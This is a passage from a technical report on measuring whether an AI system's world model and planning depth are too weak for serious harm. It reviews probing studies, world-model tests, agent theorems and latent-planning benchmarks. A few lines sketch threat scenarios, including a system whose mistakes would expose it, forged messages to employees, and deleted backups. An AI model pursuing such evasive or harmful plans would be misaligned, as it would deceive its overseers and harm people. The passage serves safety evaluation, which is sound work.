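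The right control depends on what shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching an activation from a chain of thought back into a model would let it recover the right answer. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by reading the position alone. The paper also trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for the map of a grid needs a similar control, since some cells are nearly always walls.

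### When the network ignores the information

A model can also encode information it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found that models encoded linguistic properties they didn't need for their task, which was judging whether one sentence follows from another. In synthetic tests, probes could detect a property with accuracy well above chance even when it varied as random noise in the training data.

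A removal test deletes the property from the activations and checks whether behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it used, until no linear probe could read the property. Probe accuracy before removal did not predict how much removing the property hurt the model's performance. Deleting directions can also damage unrelated information, so the fair comparison is with deleting the same number of random directions. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may still encode the property non-linearly or recompute it at a later layer.

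### The map in GPT-OSS-20B

Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B, the small language model that moved through text grids, reports several measurements, and conclusions depend heavily on which one is used. Their map probe took activations from the end of the prompt and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or padding outside a small grid.

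| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Cells right on 11×11 grids, non-linear probe | 75.7% |
| Cells right on 11×11 grids, linear probe | 39.1% |
| Cells right before and after reasoning | about 75% and 60% |
| Agreement between best moves on the decoded map and the true grid | 83.9% |
| Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map | 57.9% |
| Runs in which patching a single layer changed the move | 0 of 456 |

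The gap between the two probes would arise even if the model encoded the grid linearly, so it is weak support for Arghal and colleagues' inference that the encoding is non-linear. A linear probe with this input adds a score from the activations to a score from the coordinates, and the activation score is the same for every cell in a grid. The probe therefore can't place the goal at one cell on one grid and at a different cell on another, so we can learn very little about the model from its 39.1% accuracy. The Othello probes avoided this problem by having separate weights for each square.

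The 75.7% is also hard to interpret because a guess that ignores the activations could score about as high. In the sample grids in the model's instructions, all the outer cells are walls. If the 11×11 grids have the same border, guessing that every outer cell is a wall and every inner cell is open would get 98% of cells right on a grid without inner walls, and about 72% in a typical maze without loops. This guess would never find the agent or the goal, whereas the probe labelled 72–100% of agent cells and 83–99% of goal cells correctly, depending on grid size. The researchers gave rare cell types extra weight when training the probe, which helps it find them but also makes it label neighbouring cells "agent" and "goal". The model clearly represents roughly where it is and where it has to go, but the overall percentage is a poor measure of this. The paper reports no control task for the map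 probe. An easy one would be to pair each grid's labels with activations from a different grid and see how much accuracy remains.

The fall from 75% to 60% after reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that the world model got worse. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model can look up a wall and doesn't need to keep a full map at the last token. When the researchers probed for the distance to the goal, the average error of the non-linear probe fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 after it. Probing only for cells and probing only for distance would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether reasoning weakened the representation. The results also depended on the layer, with the middle of the three tested layers giving the most accurate map.

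#### Moves that fit the wrong map

The 57.9% in the table suggests that many of the agent's wrong moves were sensible given a mistaken map. The share ranged from 37.4% on the most maze-like grids to 88.4% on grids with few walls.

Poor search could also explain this figure. The probe often misses walls, so the decoded map is more open than the true grid, and on an open map every step towards the goal is a good one. An agent with a perfect map but no search, which always steps towards the goal and gets stuck in pockets, would also make mistakes that look right on the decoded map. Telling a poor map from poor search requires a comparison, for example with the moves of a simulated agent that has the true map and looks only one step ahead.

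The true grid also explains the agent's moves better than the decoded map does. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were best on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not best on the decoded map, 61.1% to 86.6% were best on the true grid, depending on its size. So the model must use information about the grid that the probe misses. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference partly to forcing a blurred map to give one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the true grid did, but this would be expected anyway because each extra candidate makes more moves count as best.

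#### Patching the activations

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They copied activations from one run into the other and checked whether the move changed. Copying a single layer never changed the move, whether at the grid tokens or at the tokens where the probe had read the map. Copying every layer at once did change it, but only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. When both grids had the same best move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure itself did not disrupt the model's choice.

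Neither result shows much about the decoded map. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. But the failure of single-layer replacements doesn't show that the model doesn't use the map, because the untouched layers still carry the original information. A better test would be to edit several consecutive layers at the end of the prompt, along the directions the probe reads, as it was for Othello. Arghal and colleagues say the causal link is still an open question.

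#### Plans, keys and fog

The plan decoder is also a probe, and its results also depend on whether it is applied before or after the model reasons. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the next move from 41.5% to 66.5%, but made sequences of five or more moves harder to decode. A bound on multi-step plans measured only after reasoning would therefore be too low. Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself, since a decoder with four layers did no better overall than one with two. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because they trained the decoder on only 3,000 runs and a larger one can overfit.

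An agent's behaviour depends on more than its map, so behaviour alone can't measure the map. In addition to the useless-key test, the researchers built grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a key with no function. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and its success rate was 71.4%, against 75.5% without the key. It could fail in this way even with an accurate map. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is consistent with a representation that isn't tied to one layout, but it doesn't prove that the changes had no effect.

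In a preliminary version, fog hid the cells that the agent hadn't yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked and entered dead ends. Revealed cells stayed visible in the prompt, so the models didn't have to remember them. Their written reasoning was mostly about the next step and almost never about earlier moves, so these errors look more like a failure of search than of the map.

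#### Which figure a threshold could use

The most sensible of these figures for a threshold is the agreement between the best moves on the decoded map and on the true grid, because it reflects that a missed wall on the only route to the goal matters more than ten in a far corner. The agreement was 83.9% on average but 57.6% on the most maze-like grids, so a threshold would have to specify the kind of grid.

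The best probe result is only a lower bound on the information in the activations, because a better probe, another layer or other labels might recover a better map. To argue that the activations contain little more information, an evaluator could train a similar network to hold a map of known quality and check that the same range of probes recovers it. This would give the method's detection limit for one planted map, although a naturally learned map might have a different form.

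### Whether the implied world is coherent

Some researchers infer a model's world model from its outputs instead of using probes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why accurate predictions aren't enough to show that a model has a world model. In the example, players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until all are full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

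Their tests therefore look at longer continuations. In the compression test, the model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, the two sequences lead to different states, and the model should allow some continuation after one that it rules out after the other. Both tests need a probability threshold for what counts as "allowed", and the researchers chose at least 1% for each token.

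They applied the tests to networks trained to predict turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and one from random walks. The last column below gives the share of routes that were valid when each turn had a 10% chance of a detour onto the legal street the network ranked lowest.

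| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A threshold on probe accuracy would barely separate the three networks, but two of them fail when a detour takes them off their route. The distinction test predicts these failures much better. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network, they got impossible streets and flyovers across other streets. Routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors gave a far better reconstruction, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws. Yet this network handled every detour at the 10% rate, so an incoherent map can be good enough for a demanding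 task.

The same tests separated two Othello networks that had similar probe results. The network trained on random games did well and kept playing legally after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Language models had the same weakness in seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but its compression score was only 0.21. These models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

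#### What a model carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a model relies on its supposed world model when it learns something new. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, fine-tune the model on a few examples of each, and look at its answers to other inputs. If the model relies on the state, it should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state.

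One network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. But when it was fine-tuned to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

Two different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves. The networks tended to treat such boards alike, and a network fine-tuned to output the board often got squares wrong while still implying exactly the right moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. This is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy with which Nanda and colleagues read the board from an Othello network, because the two tests measure different things. A network can contain the board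 and use it to choose moves, yet generalise from something simpler when it learns a new task from a few examples. For a component bound, the new-task test measures how easily someone could redirect the model, and a poor score doesn't show that the model is weak at its present task.

#### An opponent that looks for errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, apply a stricter standard to chess. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence of moves. This definition doesn't require deciding how much probability counts as "allowed". They search for counterexamples with an opponent that always plays the legal move most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

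None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the most data made legal predictions 99.75–99.98% of the time on ordinary test games, yet the opponent forced an illegal move in nearly every game against most of them. The most resistant networks were trained on 16 million human games. The opponent beat one of these in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each player. That network had apparently learned the rules less well than it had learned which positions people usually reach.

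Balogh and Jelasity also probed the networks' final layer for the position of the pieces. They used another opponent that tried to make the probe misread the board. The networks trained on the most data still made illegal moves against it, but at most 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe recovered. The probe usually had the board right when the network moved illegally. Training a network to predict the board as well as the next move made almost no difference to its soundness. They conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of these networks. However, they probed only the last layer, where a network prepares its output, so an earlier layer could still hold a board that the network uses, as in networks trained on Othello.

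Unsoundness alone isn't evidence that a world model is too weak to matter. One illegal move is enough to show that a network is unsound, and the events an agent encounters aren't usually chosen to expose its mistakes. The error rate against an opponent that isn't looking for errors is more informative. Against an opponent that played the legal move they rated most likely, the networks with the most training data still made an illegal move in 17–93% of games, depending on how they were trained.

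## World model: how much error a capable agent can have

An evaluator needs a rule that converts errors in the world model into lost capability to turn error rates like those of the chess networks into a component bound. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An agent with an inaccurate model therefore can't achieve that range of goals. This result is the closest anyone has come to the theorem Altair hoped for, although it covers only one part of agency.

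People have long disagreed about whether competent behaviour needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can simply react to it. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 was supposed to prove that anything which controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller responds to each state in a fixed way, and that this response could be the same for every state.

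### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The new theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, where an agent that takes action a in state s reaches state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its world model is its estimate of these transition probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable success probability, as a fraction of it. An agent satisfies the guarantee for a given δ and n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

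$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. Depth is measured in sub-goals rather than time, because a sub-goal such as "eventually reach the door" has no deadline.

The proof recovers the agent's model from the choices it makes when given either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes and falls shut after each opening. The agent must first press a red or a blue button, then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The agent controls only the choice of button, so it has to judge which outcome is more likely.

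For k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the agent should press blue. For k = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it should press red. An evaluator who raises k from 0 sees the agent switch from blue to red at 3 and estimates the probability as 3/10, without asking the agent for the probability or looking at its activations.

An agent with a higher failure rate can switch at the wrong place. With δ = 0.1, it may choose the less likely event only if that event is at least 90% as likely as the other. Neither k = 2 nor k = 3 meets this condition, so the agent still switches at 3. With δ = 0.5, it can switch anywhere from 2 to 4, and the estimate can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More pushes narrow this range, because the share of pushes that open the door varies less. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for getting the required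 result. The button adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21.

### Turning the theorem into a capability bound

Theorem 1 states that, for any agent with this guarantee, the estimate P̂ recovered in this way satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. An agent with this guarantee must therefore act as if the door's probability of opening were between about 0.4 and 0.6.

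To get a bound on capability, we can solve for n. If the recovered estimate is off by ε, the guarantee can hold only for

$$n \le 1 + \frac{2P(1-P)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\delta)}$$

With ε = 0.2 and P = 0.5, the guarantee can hold to a depth of at most 14 at δ = 0.1 and 126 at δ = 0.9. The table gives the greatest possible depth for other errors, also at P = 0.5.

| Error in the implied probability | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
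| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 26 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 101 | 501 |
| 0.05 | 223 | 401 | 2,001 |

Halving the error roughly quadruples the possible depth. To choose a column, an evaluator must decide how much failure is tolerable in the danger scenario. If the first mistake would expose the system and end the attempt, a harmful plan needs a low δ. If failed attempts have no consequences and the system can retry, δ = 0.9 may be low enough. So the same model error can be well below the danger threshold in one scenario and above it in another.

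These depths are upper bounds, and the true limits can be much lower, because the proof uses a general inequality that is loose for this distribution. With 25 pushes (depth 51), P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the exact probabilities require the agent to switch at 12 or 13, so its estimate is off by at most 0.02, while the proof's bound is 0.105. This looseness is safe for an evaluator who wants to show weakness, because it overstates what an inaccurate agent might manage.

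The bound also depends heavily on P. If a guard looks up on 1% of occasions and the agent acts as if he never does, the error is only 0.01, and at δ = 0.1 the formula leaves the guarantee possible up to depth 221. An agent can therefore know nothing about rare events and still be competent at most things. But when an action always has the same result, as on the grid, P(1 − P) is zero and the formula allows no error. An agent whose choices imply that a single wall is open fails the guarantee at depth 3, because it will bet on an event that cannot happen, even though it may still reach the goal on nearly every grid.

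This last case shows the main weakness of the capability bound. The guarantee covers every goal up to a certain depth, so an agent loses it by failing at any one of them, even an unusual goal such as a bet about doors. An agent that isn't a reliable generalist at that depth could still complete the particular sequence of 15 sub-goals that leads to a harm.

### Agents that fail the guarantee and still know a lot

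Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action could have up to five results. The agents learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and planned with it. The recovery method had access only to the agents' choices.

With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the error for the agents trained on 10,000 steps only to 0.031. Most of the remaining error presumably comes from the agents themselves, since they were trained on a limited number of steps. The error also fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average shortfall of 4%.

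Every one of these agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case δ was 1 and Theorem 1 placed no limit on the error in its world model. An evaluator using only the theorem could not have distinguished the best-trained agents from the worst. The average shortfall was much more informative, but its link to model error is an experimental result from one small environment, and the theorem doesn't cover it. The agents also had explicit world models by design, so the experiment shows that the method can find an existing model, but it is not evidence that agents trained in other ways acquire one.

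An agent doesn't need an accurate world model if its goals must come true immediately after its first action, the case covered by Theorem 2. To act optimally, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would press the same button whether two buttons' chances of working were 60% and 50% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could infer any limit on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. The agent can therefore behave perfectly over one step even if its implied model has a large error, so a bound based on the theorem can't rule out harms that take only one step.

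### Where the theorem stops applying

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the new bound requires δ below 0.5 and is looser. With 25 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105. Cifuentes also shows that a narrower competence is enough, on goals that offer a choice between only two sequences.

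The limit at 0.5 matters for safety. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons succeeds half the time, whatever the door does. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent, so the coin-tosser satisfies the guarantee on these goals at δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the door. A language model usually samples its tokens at random, so the table's δ = 0.9 column may not apply to it. If it doesn't, the theorem gives no bound on capability for harms that an agent can cause despite failing often.

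The remaining assumptions are harder to satisfy outside a game. The environment must be finite, its probabilities must never change, and the agent must be able to get back to any state. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a deleted backup or a revoked password, which are common in scenarios of serious harm. The proof depends on this assumption because the agent has to return to the same state repeatedly. Richens and colleagues expect a capable agent to need even more knowledge in realistic environments, but they don't prove this. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt does show that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, which requires more than predicting transitions.

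A failed activation probe doesn't trigger the theorem either, because the theorem concerns a model recovered from the policy, meaning the whole set of the agent's responses to different histories and goals. Suppose an agent had a table listing which button to press for each value of k. An evaluator could recover the door's probability by comparing the entries, even though the agent would look up only one entry at a time and no single set of activations need contain that probability. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. In the setting of Theorem 1, the agent receives the goal as an input, and the evaluator recovers the model by changing that input. If the agent instead has to work out its situation from its own experience, its memory must contain the information, and showing this requires a different theorem. A map probe's error also can't be used as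 ε, because the probe's error concerns the present state, while ε concerns what an action will do.

An agent may also know a lot but plan badly. The grid agent with a perfect map and no search would fail the guarantee, and its choices would suggest a poor model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate such an agent's knowledge, and that a probe might find what the method misses. If the evaluator assumes instead that the agent plans well according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true. But an evaluator who suspects that the agent's search is weak can't make that assumption.

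### Certifying one transition at a time

Since the guarantee covers every goal, poor performance in one area of the environment is enough to break it. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for agents that always make the same choice for a given state and goal, regardless of earlier states. If such an agent is less than optimal at even one goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some depth at which it fails the guarantee.

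The proof repeats the goal at which the agent falls short. An agent that is 99% as good as the best possible one drops below 90% of the best after doing the same thing 11 times in a row, returning to the start each time, and below 10% after 230 repetitions. Every imperfect agent that the proof covers therefore fails the guarantee at some depth, so an evaluator has to report the depth. Failing at depth 5 is much worse than failing at depth 500. The proof doesn't cover agents that use their memory, as a language model does when it reads its earlier steps.

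Lu and colleagues propose to certify the agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their goals are again bets on how often something happens, but the agent now has to choose between exactly r occurrences and exactly r + 1. The best possible chance of success depends on this one transition and on nothing else in the environment. If the agent's choices stay within δ of the best, its implied probability is off by at most

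$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

for δ below 0.5. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.043, compared with 0.105 from Theorem 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because n in this proof counts tries, and 51 tries make a goal of depth 103. If both goals have depth 51, the figures are about 0.055 and 0.105. The new bound is still tighter, but it can't fall below 0.031 on these numbers however deep the goals are, whereas Theorem 1's bound goes to zero. Beyond a depth of about 500, Theorem 1 gives the tighter bound.

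In a test with 20 states, a key and a door, the certified transitions had much smaller errors than the uncertified ones. A second test used a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch the key and open the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to write on the paper. This is only one pair of tasks, but it suggests that an agent can do well when its world model is accurate for the few steps the task depends on.

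#### Whether the method can certify ignorance

A safety argument based on an agent's weakness would require certifying what the agent doesn't know, and this method can't do that. At δ = 0.01, 26% of the transitions passed the test with 25 tries but only 3.2% passed with 400. The share fell because the test became stricter, not because the agents knew less. Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, because bad performance there could come from poor planning as well as a wrong model.

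The paper also proves a lower bound on how wrong an agent's model must be when the agent fails. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the agent plans within 10% of the best according to its own model, and finds that it succeeds less than half the time on 50-step goals that a perfect agent would always achieve. The result guarantees only that the model is wrong somewhere by more than 0.4 percentage points, because small errors can add up over 50 steps.

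For the certification, an evaluator also needs the true transition probability, or a reliable estimate of it, to check the agent's choices against. This is easy to get in a simulator but much harder to get for the steps of a serious harm, such as a particular employee believing a forged message. Without it, the evaluator can't show that the agent has the probability wrong.

### How model error limits the plans made with the model

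The argument so far has gone from an agent's competence to the accuracy of its world model. The reverse question is how well an agent can plan when its model is slightly wrong. In reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), the standard answer is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Lu and colleagues prove a version of it for goals that take n steps.

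Let Δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. If the same plan runs in the real world and in the model, each step can take the two runs to different states for the first time with a probability of at most Δ. The probability that they differ at any point in n steps is then at most nΔ, so the plan's real chance of success differs from its predicted chance by at most nΔ.

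An agent that picks the best plan according to its model can lose twice as much. It may overrate the chosen plan by nΔ and underrate the truly best plan by nΔ, so

$$\text{loss} \le 2n\Delta$$

With an error of 0.01 and a plan of 20 steps, the loss is at most 0.4. With an error of 0.2, the limit is already above 1 at three steps, so it no longer rules out any loss.

The lemma gives the greatest possible loss, not the expected one, so an agent with an error of 0.2 may still be able to plan more than two steps ahead. If two doors open with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and the model has 0.9 and 0.7, both errors are 0.2. The agent still picks the better door, because model error harms a plan only when it changes which plan looks best. The lemma can therefore show that an accurate model is good enough, but not that an inaccurate one is too weak.

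Searching through more plans doesn't necessarily make up for a bad world model. In *World Action Planner* by Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), a robot proposes an action, predicts the result with a learned video model, and compares nearby alternatives. The researchers bound the loss in one planning step by a sum of terms. One term shrinks with the number of alternatives N as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions searched, so halving it in three dimensions takes eight times as many alternatives. The world model's error is a separate term that doesn't depend on N. Once that term dominates, more search barely improves the bound. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is a property of the bound, not a proven floor on the robot's actual error. How far ahead an agent should plan with an inaccurate model also depends on its search.

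### Models that leave out most of the state

A model can even be wrong about nearly everything and still support perfect plans, if its errors concern things that don't affect the choice. On the grid, an agent with no record of walls could still move optimally if its model recorded, for every cell, the number of steps to the goal and which moves would reduce that number. A probe trained to find walls might do badly, and the model would be useless for predicting anything else.

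Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a precise form in 2020 under the name value equivalence. Let v be a function that assigns a value to each state, and π a policy. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if both give the same result for

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s') \mid s, \pi\right]$$

for every policy π and value function v in some chosen set. Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. The model has to get the average value of the next state right, but it can be wrong about which state that will be. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly describes a world model as a compression that depends on the task and preserves answers without necessarily reproducing every observation.

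The best-known example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Its network learned to predict rewards, the value of a position and the moves that its search would favour. Its training did not require its internal state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Using tree search with this model, MuZero played the board games at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the exact rules.

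Value equivalence also explains why Theorem 1 requires such an accurate model. As the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are equivalent to the real environment, until only the true one is left. The theorem considers an agent that must be good at a wide range of goals, including bets on each single transition, so its model can contain little error. An agent with one goal needs much less accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compare a planner that uses a learned model with a system that imitates experts. The planner's guaranteed performance doesn't depend on the number of tasks, because each observation of the environment helps with all of them. In some cases, the imitator's average loss grows with the number of tasks when the amount of training is fixed. But with few tasks and enough demonstrations, the imitator can do well without any model for planning.

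Whether a world model is too weak therefore depends on the range of goals that a harm involves. To rule out that a system can turn any goal into a plan, an evaluator could use the model's average error across the environment as evidence. To rule out one specific harm, the evaluator would need to measure the error in how the system ranks the plans that could lead to it. This requires a list of those plans and an estimate of how likely each is to work, and the measurement would miss any plan the system finds that isn't on the list.

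## Search: measuring how many steps ahead a model plans

An accurate world model is useful to an agent only if the agent uses it to choose between actions. The most natural measure of search strength is how far ahead the agent looks. Effective planning depth is the largest number of steps ahead at which predicted outcomes can be shown to affect the agent's current choice, under stated test conditions.

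An evaluator could measure how many steps ahead an agent plans on a grid by building pairs of mazes that differ only in one cell, d steps from the agent, so that the best first move is left in one maze and right in the other. If the agent gets both first moves right more often than it would by guessing, that cell influenced its choice. The evaluator then raises d until the agent does no better than chance.

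### What depth does not measure

A system can complete a long task without planning far ahead. Moving through a corridor of 1,000 cells with no side branches takes 1,000 moves but no planning, and a model that fixes errors one at a time can work on a program for hours while planning only the next edit. AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete therefore don't measure how far ahead the models plan.

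A long chain of thought is weak evidence too, since it may be mostly about the next step, as GPT-OSS-20B's was in the fog. The number of layers doesn't set a simple limit either. If each layer extends a route by one step, six layers allow a search of six steps. But if each layer joins two routes found by earlier layers, the length can double with each layer, and six layers are enough for 64 steps.

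An agent can also choose the best move without any search. It may have a stored plan, such as a route it memorised in training, or a learned rule, such as following the left wall. The evaluator can detect a stored plan by changing a distant cell, because the plan stays the same when the maze changes. A learned rule is harder to exclude, because a nearby feature may happen to predict what lies far away. If the dead ends in the test mazes usually have narrow entrances, an agent that avoids narrow entrances will seem to look many steps ahead. The evaluator has to remove such cues. Even then, a positive result shows only that distant parts of the maze influence the choice, and the agent may not have compared any alternatives.

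### A test without shortcuts

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) introduces a task without such cues to measure latent planning, which is planning that a model does within its activations without writing it out. The task uses star graphs, with a source node in the middle and k branches, each a chain of m nodes. The target is the last node of one branch. The model receives a shuffled list of which nodes are connected and has to answer immediately with the first node on the branch that leads to the target.

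All the branches have the same length and shape, and the node numbers are random, so nothing near the source marks the right branch. The model has to connect the target to the source, either by tracing the chain back from the target or by following all the branches out from the source, and both take m steps in sequence. Xu and colleagues left out m = 2 because the answer is then the target's only neighbour, which a model can copy from the list.

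A model that names a random neighbour of the source is right with probability 1/k. To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, the researchers converted accuracy to a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Guessing gives a skill of 0, and perfect answers give 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

The tests at each depth used 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model passed if its skill was significantly above zero for at least one of these, at a significance level of α = 10⁻⁵, so a model that guessed would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing at any given number of branches. In training, each model saw graphs of only one depth and got feedback only on its final answer.

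| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small transformer, 1.6 million weights | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning off | no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning off | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models. Larger models handled many branches much better than smaller models did, but handled long branches only slightly better. Adding layers or width to the small transformer didn't get it past three steps. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so seven steps is a lower bound on how far ahead that model could learn to plan.

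During training, a model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, then either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or stayed at chance, and the small transformer began to memorise its training graphs. Success across settings was partly erratic. At five steps, Qwen3-32B had a skill of 0.99 with four or five branches and about zero with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o solved every setting except four branches. A model that handles ten branches should be able to handle four, so some of these failures look like bad luck in training. GPT-4o also trained on only 100 graphs per setting. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would remove the ceiling, but they can't rule it out for the closed models.

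#### One right answer short

The test sets a high bar for crediting a model with planning, so it is too lenient as a way to show that a model's search is too weak to matter. GPT-5.4 failed at six steps without examples, despite an average skill of 0.19. The pass marks were high because each setting had only 100 test graphs. With ten branches, a model needed 26 right answers, and GPT-5.4's skill of 0.17 corresponds to 25. Over all five settings, its scores correspond to about 207 right answers out of 500, whereas guessing would give 138 on average. The difference is about seven standard deviations, so GPT-5.4 clearly did some six-step planning without examples.

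The pass mark also depends on how many graphs the researchers used. With two branches and 100 graphs, a model needs 72 right answers to pass. A model that solved 40% of the graphs and guessed the rest would average 70 and fail more often than not. With the 2,048 graphs used for the Qwen models, about 55% accuracy is enough. As with the 300 mazes, an evaluator who wants to show that a model plans no further than five steps should therefore report the highest skill at six steps that is consistent with the data.

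#### Deeper than the training

Models trained only on five-step graphs could solve some graphs with six, seven and eight steps, but no model trained directly on graphs of those lengths got above chance. So the models can carry out longer plans than they can discover when they get feedback only on the final answer. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit, although one passage says GPT-4o managed four more steps than it had trained on, which would make nine.

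When Qwen2.5-7B answered incorrectly on graphs deeper than those it was trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. The model had traced the path back from the target but stopped too early. These answers lower the skill score as much as any other error and can push it below zero, even though the model has identified the correct branch. If it were asked again with its wrong answer as the new target, it would probably answer correctly.

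Qwen models trained to write out the path from the target back to the source learned to do so within about 20 training updates. They then solved graphs with twenty steps, the most tested, almost without error. The small transformer was also trained to write out the path, and the written steps were then removed from its training one at a time until only the answer was left. It reached six latent steps on graphs with two branches, twice as many as when it was trained on answers alone.

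### What "the" depth of a model could mean

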